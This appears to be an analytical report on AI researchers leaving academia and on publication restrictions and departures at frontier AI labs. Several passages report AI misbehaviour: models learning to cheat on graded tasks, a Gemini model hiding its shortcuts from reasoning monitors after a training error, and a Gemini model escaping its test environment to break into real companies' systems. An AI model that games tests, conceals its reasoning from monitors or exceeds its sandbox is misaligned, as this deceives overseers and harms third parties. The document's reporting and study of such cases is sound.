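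Between about 2000 and 2020, the number of AI researchers in the data grew from about 3,800 to 12,000 in academia and from 3,500 to 22,500 in industry. Much of the shift toward industry may have come from people who joined a company straight after their studies. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu found that 61% of computer science PhDs who graduated in 2005 worked in academia three years later, compared with 47% of those who graduated in 2020. The share at the six companies rose from 5% to 11%, and the share in tenure-track posts fell from 26% to 15%.

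Established academics also began to leave more often. Akcigit and colleagues report that the yearly rate at which AI researchers moved from universities to industry rose from 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% in 2021. Among those under 40, the rate reached 6.6%, compared with 1.1% among older researchers. After 2017, the increase among younger researchers came entirely from moves to companies that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees.

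The pay gap between the best-paid 1% in industry and in academia grew about fivefold from 2001 to 2021. Average academic pay fell by 22% after inflation, partly because the data include a growing number of doctoral students and adjunct teachers.

Companies attracted researchers with computing power as well as money, because AI research came to need more computing power than most universities could buy. Companies that could pay very high salaries often had the largest computers too, so the effects of pay and computing power are hard to separate. None of these studies measured how much computing power each researcher could use.

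*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) uses publication records to examine who leaves academia. Young, highly cited researchers at leading institutions were the most likely to leave, particularly for large technology companies. The paper estimates that researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations. Schneier and Sanders (2026) made this estimate well known in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*.

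That ratio comes from a statistical model and compares two very different groups, so it does not mean that most young stars leave. If the experienced researchers had a 0.05% chance of moving in a given year, the young stars would have a 5% chance, and 95 out of 100 would still be at a university a year later.

Schneier and Sanders argue that universities should compete by offering intellectual freedom and recognition instead of trying to match company salaries. The ICLR results show a difficulty with this strategy, because a university that gives young researchers time and freedom to publish also helps companies notice them. The university may therefore attract more young researchers without retaining more.

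### Papers and patents after the move

Researchers publish much less after they leave academia. To measure the change, Akcigit and colleagues compared people who moved from universities to industry between 2004 and 2018 with people who moved between academic employers. Both groups chose to change jobs, so this comparison is fairer than one with academics who stayed in their jobs.

Three years after moving to industry, researchers were writing 65% fewer papers a year than would be expected from the comparison group. They had averaged about 2.1 papers a year before leaving, and a 65% cut would reduce that to about 0.7. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year, which was 65% before the move, was 30 percentage points lower.

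Patents rose by 530%, from an average of 0.06 a year to 0.38, or roughly one every two and a half years. The percentage is imprecise because so few people held patents before moving. Its 95% range is about 120% to 1,700%, compared with 57% to 71% for the fall in papers.

The figures show that researchers' output shifted towards work that their employers own. The rise in patents doesn't measure secrecy, because patents are public and the data don't include trade secrets.

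Miserocchi, Noray and Wu found a similar fall among people who joined the six large companies. They compared these people with researchers who took tenure-track jobs, and followed both groups for five years. Conference papers fell by 57% overall, 46% in AI and about 65% in other areas of computer science. They counted only conference papers, so work released only as a company report or online preprint would look like a lost publication.

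They also estimated that, as a result, public research was missing about 1,050 papers a year in AI and 1,978 in the rest of computer science. They urge caution about both numbers. Researchers who hope to join a top company may publish unusually often beforehand, in which case the later fall is partly a return to normal and the estimates are too high. If these researchers would have published even more by staying on their earlier path, the estimates are too low.

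The total of 1,050 missing papers may also be too high because of co-authorship. The estimated loss in AI is about 0.1 papers per person per year, so the total implies more than 10,000 people. If the calculation adds up each person's loss, it counts twice any paper that two of them would have written together. Colleagues who stayed at universities may also have published some of the papers counted as missing.

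The quality of the remaining papers is harder to judge. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers' work tended to be less novel and had less impact after they moved to industry. A literature survey, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), adds that the decline grew with time in industry and that the work also became less disruptive, meaning later researchers were less likely to cite it in place of the older work it built on. An earlier study by members of Jurowetzki's team, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), found that citations rose temporarily after a move.

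Miserocchi, Noray and Wu instead found that people who joined the six companies became more likely to write AI papers in the most cited tenth. Their chance of doing so in a given year rose by 0.4 percentage points from a base of 0.8%. The same people became less likely to write any AI paper that others cited. Both sets of findings could be true if large companies produce a few very influential papers and many of their researchers publish little. The studies also covered different employers, and citations measure attention rather than novelty.

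Publication rules could explain part of the fall in papers, but so could other changes. Companies may give researchers engineering work that doesn't produce papers. Publishing also matters less to people who no longer need it for tenure, and some may have moved because they were tired of writing papers. Large companies also sometimes hire researchers mainly to keep them away from rivals, according to a working paper by Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian that the International Center for Law & Economics discusses in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*. If so, some of the missing research may never have been done.

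Within AI, publications fell least in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, although the field was already commercially valuable. Google and OpenAI published several of its main advances in those years. Companies did not always keep commercially valuable research secret, at least before the current generation of models.

### Returning to a university

About 70% of the AI researchers who moved from academia to industry were still in industry five years later, according to Akcigit and colleagues. Many of the other 30% may have returned to academia, but some may have left the US data, for example by moving abroad.

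Yearly moves look much rarer in the other study. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu report that about 0.9% of researchers with PhDs at the six large companies moved to academia each year, compared with 2.7% at other companies. About 5% of academics with PhDs moved to industry each year. The 70% figure describes a different group, all of whom had recently worked at a university and some of whom may have been on leave with a job to return to, while many company researchers had never held an academic post.

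Company researchers who kept publishing were more likely to return to academia. At the six companies, researchers with an AI paper in a given year were 0.5 percentage points more likely to move to academia the next year, an increase equal to more than half the usual rate. People who already planned to return had a reason to keep publishing, so the papers may not have caused the moves. But the pattern fits how universities hire, and it suggests that a strict publication rule could make it harder to return to academia from a company job.

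Some academics avoid choosing between universities and companies by working for both. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside higher education rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. These figures are probably too low, because their records leave out most consulting income.

The Census data end in 2021 and the career profiles in 2023, so neither can show whether the much higher salaries since then have made returns to universities rarer, or stricter rules at AI companies have made them more common.

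### What this means for safety researchers

Many AI researchers have evidently taken jobs where they publish less and usually earn more, though they may still have disliked publishing less. The data also don't record what each employer allowed, so a researcher who was forbidden to publish looks the same in them as one who lost interest.

Frontier labs are mostly missing from these results. The group of six includes Google DeepMind, through its parent company Alphabet, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The ICLR authors had all submitted by 2020, a year before Anthropic was founded, and "large language model" first appeared as a keyword in the conference data in 2022.

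Papers may also matter less as a signal of ability among safety researchers, because the field is small and employers may know from personal contact who is good. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that universities are well placed to do long-term work on robustness, alignment and safety, which companies may neglect. They did not measure how much of this work either sector does.

The signalling research shows why a publication ban might not increase departures, even if researchers hate it. The ban makes the job less attractive, but it also hides good work from employers who might otherwise make an offer. Established researchers already have a public record and can still leave, but a junior researcher who joined straight from a PhD has much less to show and may stay for lack of alternatives.

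A publication ban hurts able researchers most. In the example with Wu's formula, a paper raised outside employers' estimate of a researcher from 30% to 52%, and a year without one lowered it to 21%. If a company lets nobody publish and outsiders know this, they can't infer anything from the absence of a paper, so their estimate stays at 30% for everyone. This hurts researchers who would have published and helps those who would have had nothing to publish. If outsiders don't know about the ban, they treat everyone at the company as having produced nothing, and their estimate falls to 21% even for its best researchers. A junior researcher who accepts a job with strict secrecy therefore has a reason to want the employer's publication rules to be public, even if the research has to stay secret.

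## How AI companies decide what may be published

Researchers at frontier labs generally need permission to submit a paper to a conference or post it online. Much of what outsiders know about how companies decide comes from current and former staff who spoke to reporters, often anonymously. Their accounts cover AI researchers in general and rarely discuss safety teams separately.

### One paper's path through review

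Suppose a safety researcher at an AI company has built a monitor, an AI model that reads another model's written reasoning and flags attempts to cheat on a task. In tests, it catches 80 of 100 attempts. The draft paper describes how the company trained the monitored model, includes the 20 attempts the monitor missed, and quotes customers' conversations. It also reports that the monitor catches 90 of 100 attempts by a competitor's model.

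The researcher's manager would probably read the draft first. It might then go to colleagues in product, security, legal and public relations. The product team may want to cut the training details because a competitor could copy them. Security staff may object to anything that would help an intruder get around the monitor. Someone who works on misuse may want to remove the 20 successful attempts because customers could imitate them.

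A lawyer would ask about the customers' conversations, which may contain personal information. Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, faced this problem in a study of Gemini and removed personal details from the 50,000 randomly chosen user prompts it used. The lawyer may also want to delay the paper until the company has filed a patent. The comparison also suggests that the company's own model is harder to monitor than its competitor's, which could hurt the company's reputation.

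If the author makes every change, readers will still learn that the monitor misses one attempt in five, but they won't be able to study the missed attempts or repeat the test. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which researchers tried to reproduce published AI results. They succeeded with 6 of 7 papers that shared both code and data, but with only 5 of 15 that shared data alone. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that a paper can lose much of its scientific value in passing review.

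Each extra required approval also makes a refusal more likely. If five reviewers each approve 90% of papers, and their decisions are independent, 59% of papers get past all five. Real reviewers often object to the same papers, so the true share would be higher.

An author who disagrees with a decision can do little except revise the paper, wait, or ask a more senior manager to reconsider. Resigning doesn't help much, because the company normally owns the copyright in the draft and the confidentiality agreement still applies. Whistleblower laws may protect a report to the authorities about a serious danger, but they don't give anyone a right to publish a conference paper.

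Google says its staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated internal channels, according to IBTimes UK. Andreas Kirsch, the former DeepMind scientist who published his non-disparagement clause, said he had objected to the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026 and nothing had changed. His complaint was about a contract, so it is only indirect evidence of how Google would handle an appeal over a paper.

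### Google DeepMind's embargo

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They said the purpose was to protect the company's lead in AI.

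Google DeepMind began requiring researchers to get several approvals before publishing, and it placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), Investing.com's summary of the original report, gives six months as a fixed period for certain papers, while ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes delays of up to six months and adds that DeepMind refused to release some papers at all.

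If there is a 10% chance each month that another group will publish the same result first, a researcher has a 47% chance of losing the credit during a six-month embargo. The researcher may also miss a conference deadline and have to wait for the next one. One anonymous researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is a "career killer", and ITdaily reports that some people left DeepMind over the rules.

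The scientists also complained that DeepMind held back findings to protect its reputation. Some of this work showed Google's models performing worse than competitors'. Other work exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily reports that DeepMind blocked some papers on other companies' vulnerabilities to avoid looking hostile. If both complaints are accurate, reviewers were avoiding controversy as well as protecting Gemini. Safety researchers spend much of their time looking for weaknesses in AI models, and either practice could stop them from publishing what they find.

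Google has a commercial reason to be careful about what it publishes. Its researchers developed the transformer, the design behind most modern AI models, but the company was slow to profit from it.

DeepMind replied that it still shared a great deal of research and remained committed to advancing the field while balancing its strategic and competitive interests. It acknowledged that its policy had changed and attributed this to its 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that because of commercial pressure some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable.

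Hassabis's remark and the company's reply confirm that DeepMind became less open, partly because of competition. The evidence that it blocked papers is weaker because it comes from a few anonymous people in a large organisation. It is also unclear from these accounts how many papers DeepMind delayed or refused, and whether safety papers counted as strategic.

It is unclear how much the embargo protects Google. Albergotti writes that people at leading labs often told him secrecy doesn't slow AI progress, because staff move between companies so quickly that the research might as well be public. If they are right, a competitor can learn a delayed result by hiring someone who knows it, while the author still waits six months for credit.

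### Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) had a reputation for openness. In 2025, Meta began requiring an additional review before FAIR could publish, according to The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group*. Six people familiar with the change said some members of the lab saw it as a new restriction on their freedom. Meta had also pushed FAIR to contribute more to its products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors.

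Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR, reportedly considered resigning as its chief scientist, though The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* links this partly to Meta's choice of another chief scientist for its newer AI group. Both articles rely on unnamed sources for their accounts of the new rule, and neither explains who reviews the papers or on what grounds.

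OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers only security flaws that its staff or AI systems find in other organisations' software. A security engineer who did not find the flaw checks the report for accuracy, reproducibility and quality. A program manager then coordinates private disclosure to the software's maintainer. OpenAI usually makes the flaw public only if the maintainer agrees, but it reserves the right to make exceptions.

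This procedure separates whether a finding is correct from when the public should hear about it. It delays disclosure for a clear reason, to let someone fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. However, the policy doesn't cover research papers, so it doesn't show how OpenAI treats a result that would embarrass the company or help a competitor.

OpenAI has agreed to limit its power to censor unfavourable findings by outsiders. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four organisations that will examine its models from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six there for four months and publish two reports. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

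Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish information it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. An employee whose company removes a key result from a paper usually has no similar right to tell readers that something is missing.

Anthropic publishes some findings that reflect badly on its own models. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), an Anthropic paper, reported that reasoning models, including the company's own, don't always reveal in their written reasoning what led them to an answer. This makes the reasoning less reliable for a company that wants to use it to check whether its models are safe. But published research can't show which findings a company withheld.

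| Company | Public evidence about its rules | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Staff accounts of several approvals and a six-month embargo; the company confirmed that its policy had changed | How many papers it delays or refuses, and how it treats safety papers |
| Meta | Staff accounts of an additional review for FAIR | Who reviews papers, on what grounds and how quickly |
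| OpenAI | Written policy on software flaws; terms for Apollo's reports | Whether similar limits apply to its own researchers' papers |
| Anthropic | Published studies with unfavourable results | Who approves papers, and what the company has refused to release |

### Safety methods that also improve products

Many AI researchers would accept a simple rule that companies publish safety research and keep secret the methods that make models more capable. A safety method helps the public most if every company uses it, but publishing a way to build stronger models could help a competitor or speed up a dangerous race. Similarly, Anthropic tells staff that they may share most information with METR, but not model architectures.

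The division is easy to apply to a test of whether a model gives dangerous advice, or to a cheaper way of training a large model. It is much harder to apply to reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment method that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described in 2017. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. The developers train a second model to give each answer a score that predicts these choices, and then train the first model to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula is

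chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where a and b are the two answers' scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time.

The formula is the same whether developers ask people to choose the safer answer or the more useful one. The method can therefore teach a model to refuse dangerous requests or turn a model that only continues text into a chatbot that people will pay for. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure et al., 2025) notes that applied alignment research helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent. A reviewer in 2017 could reasonably have approved the method as safety research or blocked it as a commercial secret.

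A more recent example is a study Anthropic researchers published in August 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, including impossible tasks and tasks with faulty grading. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks but refused dangerous requests from ordinary users. It complied with such requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

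A paper showing how far bad behavior learned in training can spread is a safety result. It could also help a competitor build a better product by showing which training tasks to avoid, and a detailed description of those tasks could help someone deliberately train a model to cheat. Separate reviewers for safety, competition and misuse might therefore reach different decisions about whether to publish it.

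Sometimes a researcher can't explain a safety problem without revealing a company secret. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 wanted companies to avoid designs that would hide a model's reasoning. A paper that argued for this with evidence from an unreleased model would have to describe how the model's design works, or readers would have to take its conclusion on trust.

Companies can try to publish a finding without the details of the method. This often works for a warning, since other developers can look for the same problem in their own models, but it works less well for a solution, because they need the details to use it.

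### Counting company papers

Coakley and colleagues examined 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They used a language model to record whether each paper had at least one author who worked in industry. The share of empirical papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has declined notably since.

The figures from Coakley and colleagues show a fall in industry's share of papers, although they describe it as a fall in the number. The five conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. If industry's share fell from 30% of 6,000 papers to 20% of 12,000, for example, the number of industry papers would still rise from 1,800 to 2,400. Coakley and colleagues also count a paper with one company author and nine academics the same as one written entirely inside a company.

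The papers that companies do publish are at least as well documented as academic ones. Coakley and colleagues compared the two groups on seven items, such as whether authors shared code and described their hardware, at each conference in each year. Industry papers did better in 200 of these comparisons and academic papers in 177, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Academic papers were ahead until 2017, and industry papers since 2018. This may be because companies now mainly publish work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage, so they have little reason to hide the details.

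Strauss and colleagues studied generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies and six leading US universities. They took papers from OpenAlex, a public research database, and added research from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. They divided credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

| Institution | Citations per paper | Citations | Papers |
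|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 17,709 | 64 |
| Meta | 196 | 12,584 | 64 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 8,127 | 62 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 69,453 | 969 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 11,973 | 369 |
| Six universities together | 22 | 78,858 | 3,578 |

The companies wrote 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations. Their lead in citations was even greater in research on safety and reliability, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more than any of the universities. Yet the companies wrote fewer papers in this area, 383 compared with the universities' 795 before the adjustment for authorship.

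A publication ban at one of these companies could therefore withhold work that other safety researchers would have used heavily. But citations measure influence only roughly, and a few papers can account for a large share of them. Strauss and colleagues found that their data omitted an OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback. That paper had about 13,000 citations, and including it would raise OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters.

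They also found some evidence of a broad decline in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, which was particularly steep at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may have published less because it withheld papers to protect its competitive position and because it had changed from a pure research laboratory into the developer of Gemini.

### Other reasons for a fall in papers

The number of papers a lab publishes isn't enough to determine why its output fell. Suppose a lab publishes 100 papers one year and 70 the next. Its reviewers may have refused 30 papers, or the lab may have moved 30% of its researchers to product work and approved everything the others wrote. Researchers may also have stopped writing papers they expected the lab to refuse. In that case, the rules would have caused the fall even though the lab's records showed no refusals.

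There is good evidence that work at DeepMind changed along with its publication rules. ITdaily reports that teams working on Gemini products got more resources than research teams. Current and former staff told Fortune (2026) that the lab had become more tightly organised around improving and selling Gemini, and some researchers felt this was displacing open-ended science.

Unlike a ban, an embargo reduces the number of papers a lab publishes only temporarily. If a lab completes 100 papers a year at a steady rate and introduces a six-month embargo on all of them in January, it will publish only 50 that year. From the following year it will publish 100 again, each six months late. A sharp fall in one year could therefore come from either a delay or a ban, and researchers would need several more years of data to tell which.

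Some research moves to places that these studies don't count. DeepMind's interpretability team posts informal updates on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Strauss and colleagues counted research posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites but excluded system cards, the long documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. Google (2025) claims more than 300 research papers on AI responsibility and safety, but its definition may be broader or narrower than the one Strauss and colleagues used.

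Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have financial reasons to avoid studying or publicising the harm their products do. They found 8 company papers on misinformation, compared with 53 from universities, and 6 company papers on behavioural risks such as models that flatter or manipulate users, compared with 16 from universities. On accuracy, which includes AI models' tendency to make things up, companies published 24 papers and universities 28. Relative to their total output, companies published about twice as much as universities on accuracy, even though it is an embarrassing weakness of their products. The keyword search of titles and abstracts can't show whether missing papers were refused, abandoned or never started.

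The companies' own review records would provide better evidence. If a lab reported how many papers its staff submitted for review, how many it approved, delayed or refused, and on what grounds, outsiders could see whether unfavourable safety results were delayed or refused more often than other work. The records would still leave out papers that researchers decided not to write.

### An unfavourable result from Google

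In October 2026 Google published an embarrassing finding from its own safety research. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a mistake in an earlier training run. Google had meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, such as satisfying an automatic test without solving the problem. It accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well, so the model could reduce the penalty by not mentioning the shortcuts.

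Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, language about cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left out of its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the mistake, the model mentioned cheating about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

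Google does not suppress every unfavourable finding about its models. One published result shows that a Google model learned to conceal its cheating because of an error by Google, and that a monitor reading the model's reasoning could have missed much of it. A company might want to hide such a result, but other developers can use it to check their own training for the same mistake.

Google had relatively little to lose by publishing this result, however. The run was small and not part of any model that Google released, and the result supports Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. It also appeared in a safety report, which may go through a different review from a research paper. The report is 217 pages long, but thezvi complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that it sometimes changes which older model it compares the new one with so that the new one always looks better.

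Google's safety reporting has still improved considerably. In April 2025, the same month as the Financial Times story, Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, weeks after releasing the model. Kahn and Nolan write in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an AI governance expert called the report "meager".

Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that a Gemini model got onto the internet during tests in May 2026 and broke into three real companies' systems. Google notified the companies but did not tell the public at the time. It later told The Wall Street Journal that it hadn't thought the incidents warranted disclosure because they had caused no harm. It also said the model had stopped once it identified the systems as real. Outside safety researchers might have learned a good deal from the break-ins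 and from the model's stopping, but Google decided whether to disclose either.

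## What departures from AI companies show about publication limits

At least three people have given publication limits as a reason for leaving frontier labs. Only one of them did technical safety research, on the security of AI models. Of the other two, one worked on policy and one on economics.

### Three researchers who named publication limits

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can make AI models misbehave, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025 after seven years at Google. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he no longer believed DeepMind's leaders supported his kind of security research. He thinks research on flaws in AI should be open by default, and that scientists should be able to write papers without hedging them like legal documents. He had kept publishing only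 by forcing his papers through regardless of the rules, so outsiders could not have seen the problem by counting his papers.

Carlini posted his account four weeks before the Financial Times reported DeepMind's embargo, so the coverage can't have influenced it. But he kept the details of his complaints private, and outsiders don't know which papers DeepMind resisted or why.

He could have started a security nonprofit, for which he had several potential funders, or taken a university post. Either would probably have given him more freedom to publish. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of large models before their release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising other people, and he could leave a company after two months without wasting donors' money. In terms of the stay-or-leave model, he left DeepMind because p was low and chose Anthropic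 because m was high.

Before accepting, Carlini spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic. He concluded that the company treats safety as research and publishes it, but doesn't publish its work on training the best models or designing products. He also received assurances about his own work, but did not know whether anyone else could get them. A less famous researcher who left DeepMind for the same reason might have found Anthropic's terms no better. Carlini had committed to only one year, but he was still there in spring 2026, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

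Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He had been advising its leaders on how ready the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he was leaving because he lacked the time and freedom to publish on everything he thought important, wanted to be less biased, and had done much of what he set out to do at the company. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

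Brundage had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy, and he thought some limits were reasonable in a company. But OpenAI had become so prominent that it reviewed its publications from many angles, and for him the limits had become "too much". Looser rules might not have kept him, because even if OpenAI had let him publish a paper on AI regulation without changing a word, readers would still have had reason to suspect a conflict of interest. This problem affects policy research more than it affects work that other researchers can repeat, such as a test of a monitor.

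OpenAI broke up Brundage's team when he left and moved the team's economic research under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, according to Fortune (2024). Brundage planned to start or join a nonprofit and work on AI policy there. Fortune also reports that Sam Altman had criticised Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner wasn't a staff researcher, which suggests that the pressure on authors didn't come only from formal review.

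Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. He had grown frustrated with limits on publishing certain kinds of work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises a WIRED investigation. WIRED's sources said his farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team left. Cunningham now works at METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

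OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects. He argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes. By that reasoning, a company might reasonably hold back a finding about job losses until it had a response to offer. OpenAI's denial and Cunningham's complaint may both be accurate, since the company could have done more economic research overall while avoiding unwelcome subjects.

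Later reporting described restrictions on research before it reached publication review. According to Saunders in *AI Politics 13*, anonymous sources told a journalist that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, had stopped or sidelined several studies, including ones on AI's environmental effects, the gender gap in ChatGPT use and how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions. A researcher who resigns because a company stopped a study this early may call the problem a limit on publishing, but a faster and fairer review process would not solve it because there is no paper to review.

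### Departures for other reasons

Several well-known resignations had little or nothing to do with publishing papers. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team on controlling AI far more capable than people, resigned in May 2024 and said safety had come second to "shiny products", according to Infobae's *Renuncias de directivos en OpenAI y Anthropic* (2026). Steven Adler, another OpenAI safety researcher, announced his departure in January 2025 and called the global race towards AGI a "very risky gamble", as Nolan reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (2025).

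Alex Turner spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, presumably under the same publication rules that Carlini disliked. When he resigned in June 2026, however, he cited Google's agreement to let the US military use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Turner had first spent months trying to change the company's position from inside.

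Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving. His letter is too vague to tell whether publication limits played any part. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week over concerns about a product, namely the company's plans for advertising and the risk that ChatGPT could manipulate its users.

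Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, rather than on safety. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry, so more freedom to publish would probably not have kept him.

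Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees there have to stay for six before any of their shares vest, so he gave up all his Anthropic equity. He still held shares in OpenAI. His willingness to lose money makes it more likely he was sincere about his reasons, but has no bearing on whether he was right about the danger.

His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, shared much of his view but stayed. Hubinger publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the probability above 10% within a decade, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, but he thinks Anthropic is trying its best. Researchers with similar beliefs about the risk can therefore disagree about whether to leave, and the same is probably true of researchers who dislike the same publication rule.

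Many departures have no clear explanation. Infobae counted at least 14 senior people who left OpenAI in 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, who led its work on AI ethics. Those two left while the company was reorganising its teams to combine safety with research. A reorganisation can push people out by changing their manager, their projects or their chance of promotion, even if the rules on what they may publish stay the same.

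### Why resignation letters mislead

People who resign on principle are more likely to explain themselves in public than people who leave for a higher salary. Suppose 100 researchers leave AI companies in a year, 10 of them mainly because of publication limits. If 5 of those 10 explain their departure publicly and only 2 of the other 90 do, publication limits will account for 5 of the 7 public explanations (71%) but 10% of the departures.

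The public letters could also understate the problem, if most people who leave over publishing keep quiet about it. Nobody knows whether this error is larger than the opposite error. A researcher who wants a job at another frontier lab has reason not to look difficult about publication review, and some people's contracts forbid them to criticise a former employer. Cunningham explained his reasons only to colleagues, and outsiders know them because someone told WIRED.

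Resignation letters also leave out everyone who stayed. If 30 people at a lab object to a new rule and two resign, the rule has had only a small effect on departures, even if both letters are sincere. It may have had a much larger effect on the other 28, who might write fewer papers or choose safer subjects. Carlini acknowledged that being able to leave an otherwise excellent job over such a disagreement was a privilege, and few junior researchers have it.

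Carlini's account is good evidence that publication rules can lead a safety researcher to leave a company. Measuring how often this happens would require records of everyone who left and everyone who stayed.

### Zeki Data's figures on Google DeepMind

The largest set of figures comes from Zeki Data, a British company that analyses information about technical workers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes Zeki's analysis of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind gained about 12 of these workers for each one it lost. By the third quarter of 2026, it was gaining about two. Of the people who had left in the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

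Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with DeepMind's stricter publication rules. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions for people who care about research.

A lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean that more people are leaving. If d is the share of staff who leave in a year and R is the number of people hired for each one who leaves, then

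yearly growth = d × (R − 1)

About 9% of engineers at large technology companies leave each year, according to the venture capital firm SignalFire (2026). A lab that lost 9% of its staff a year would grow by 99% a year if it hired 12 people for each departure, and by 9% if it hired two. The ratio of hires to departures can therefore fall from 12 to 2 solely because a lab is growing more slowly, with no change in the share of staff who leave.

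DeepMind's technical staff have grown by about 27% a year since 2022, by Zeki's count. If growth had been 27% in both periods, the formula would give annual departures of about 2.5% of staff in 2023 and 27% in 2026. Growth has probably slowed since 2023, so departures have probably risen by less than this, but the published figures are not detailed enough to show how much less.

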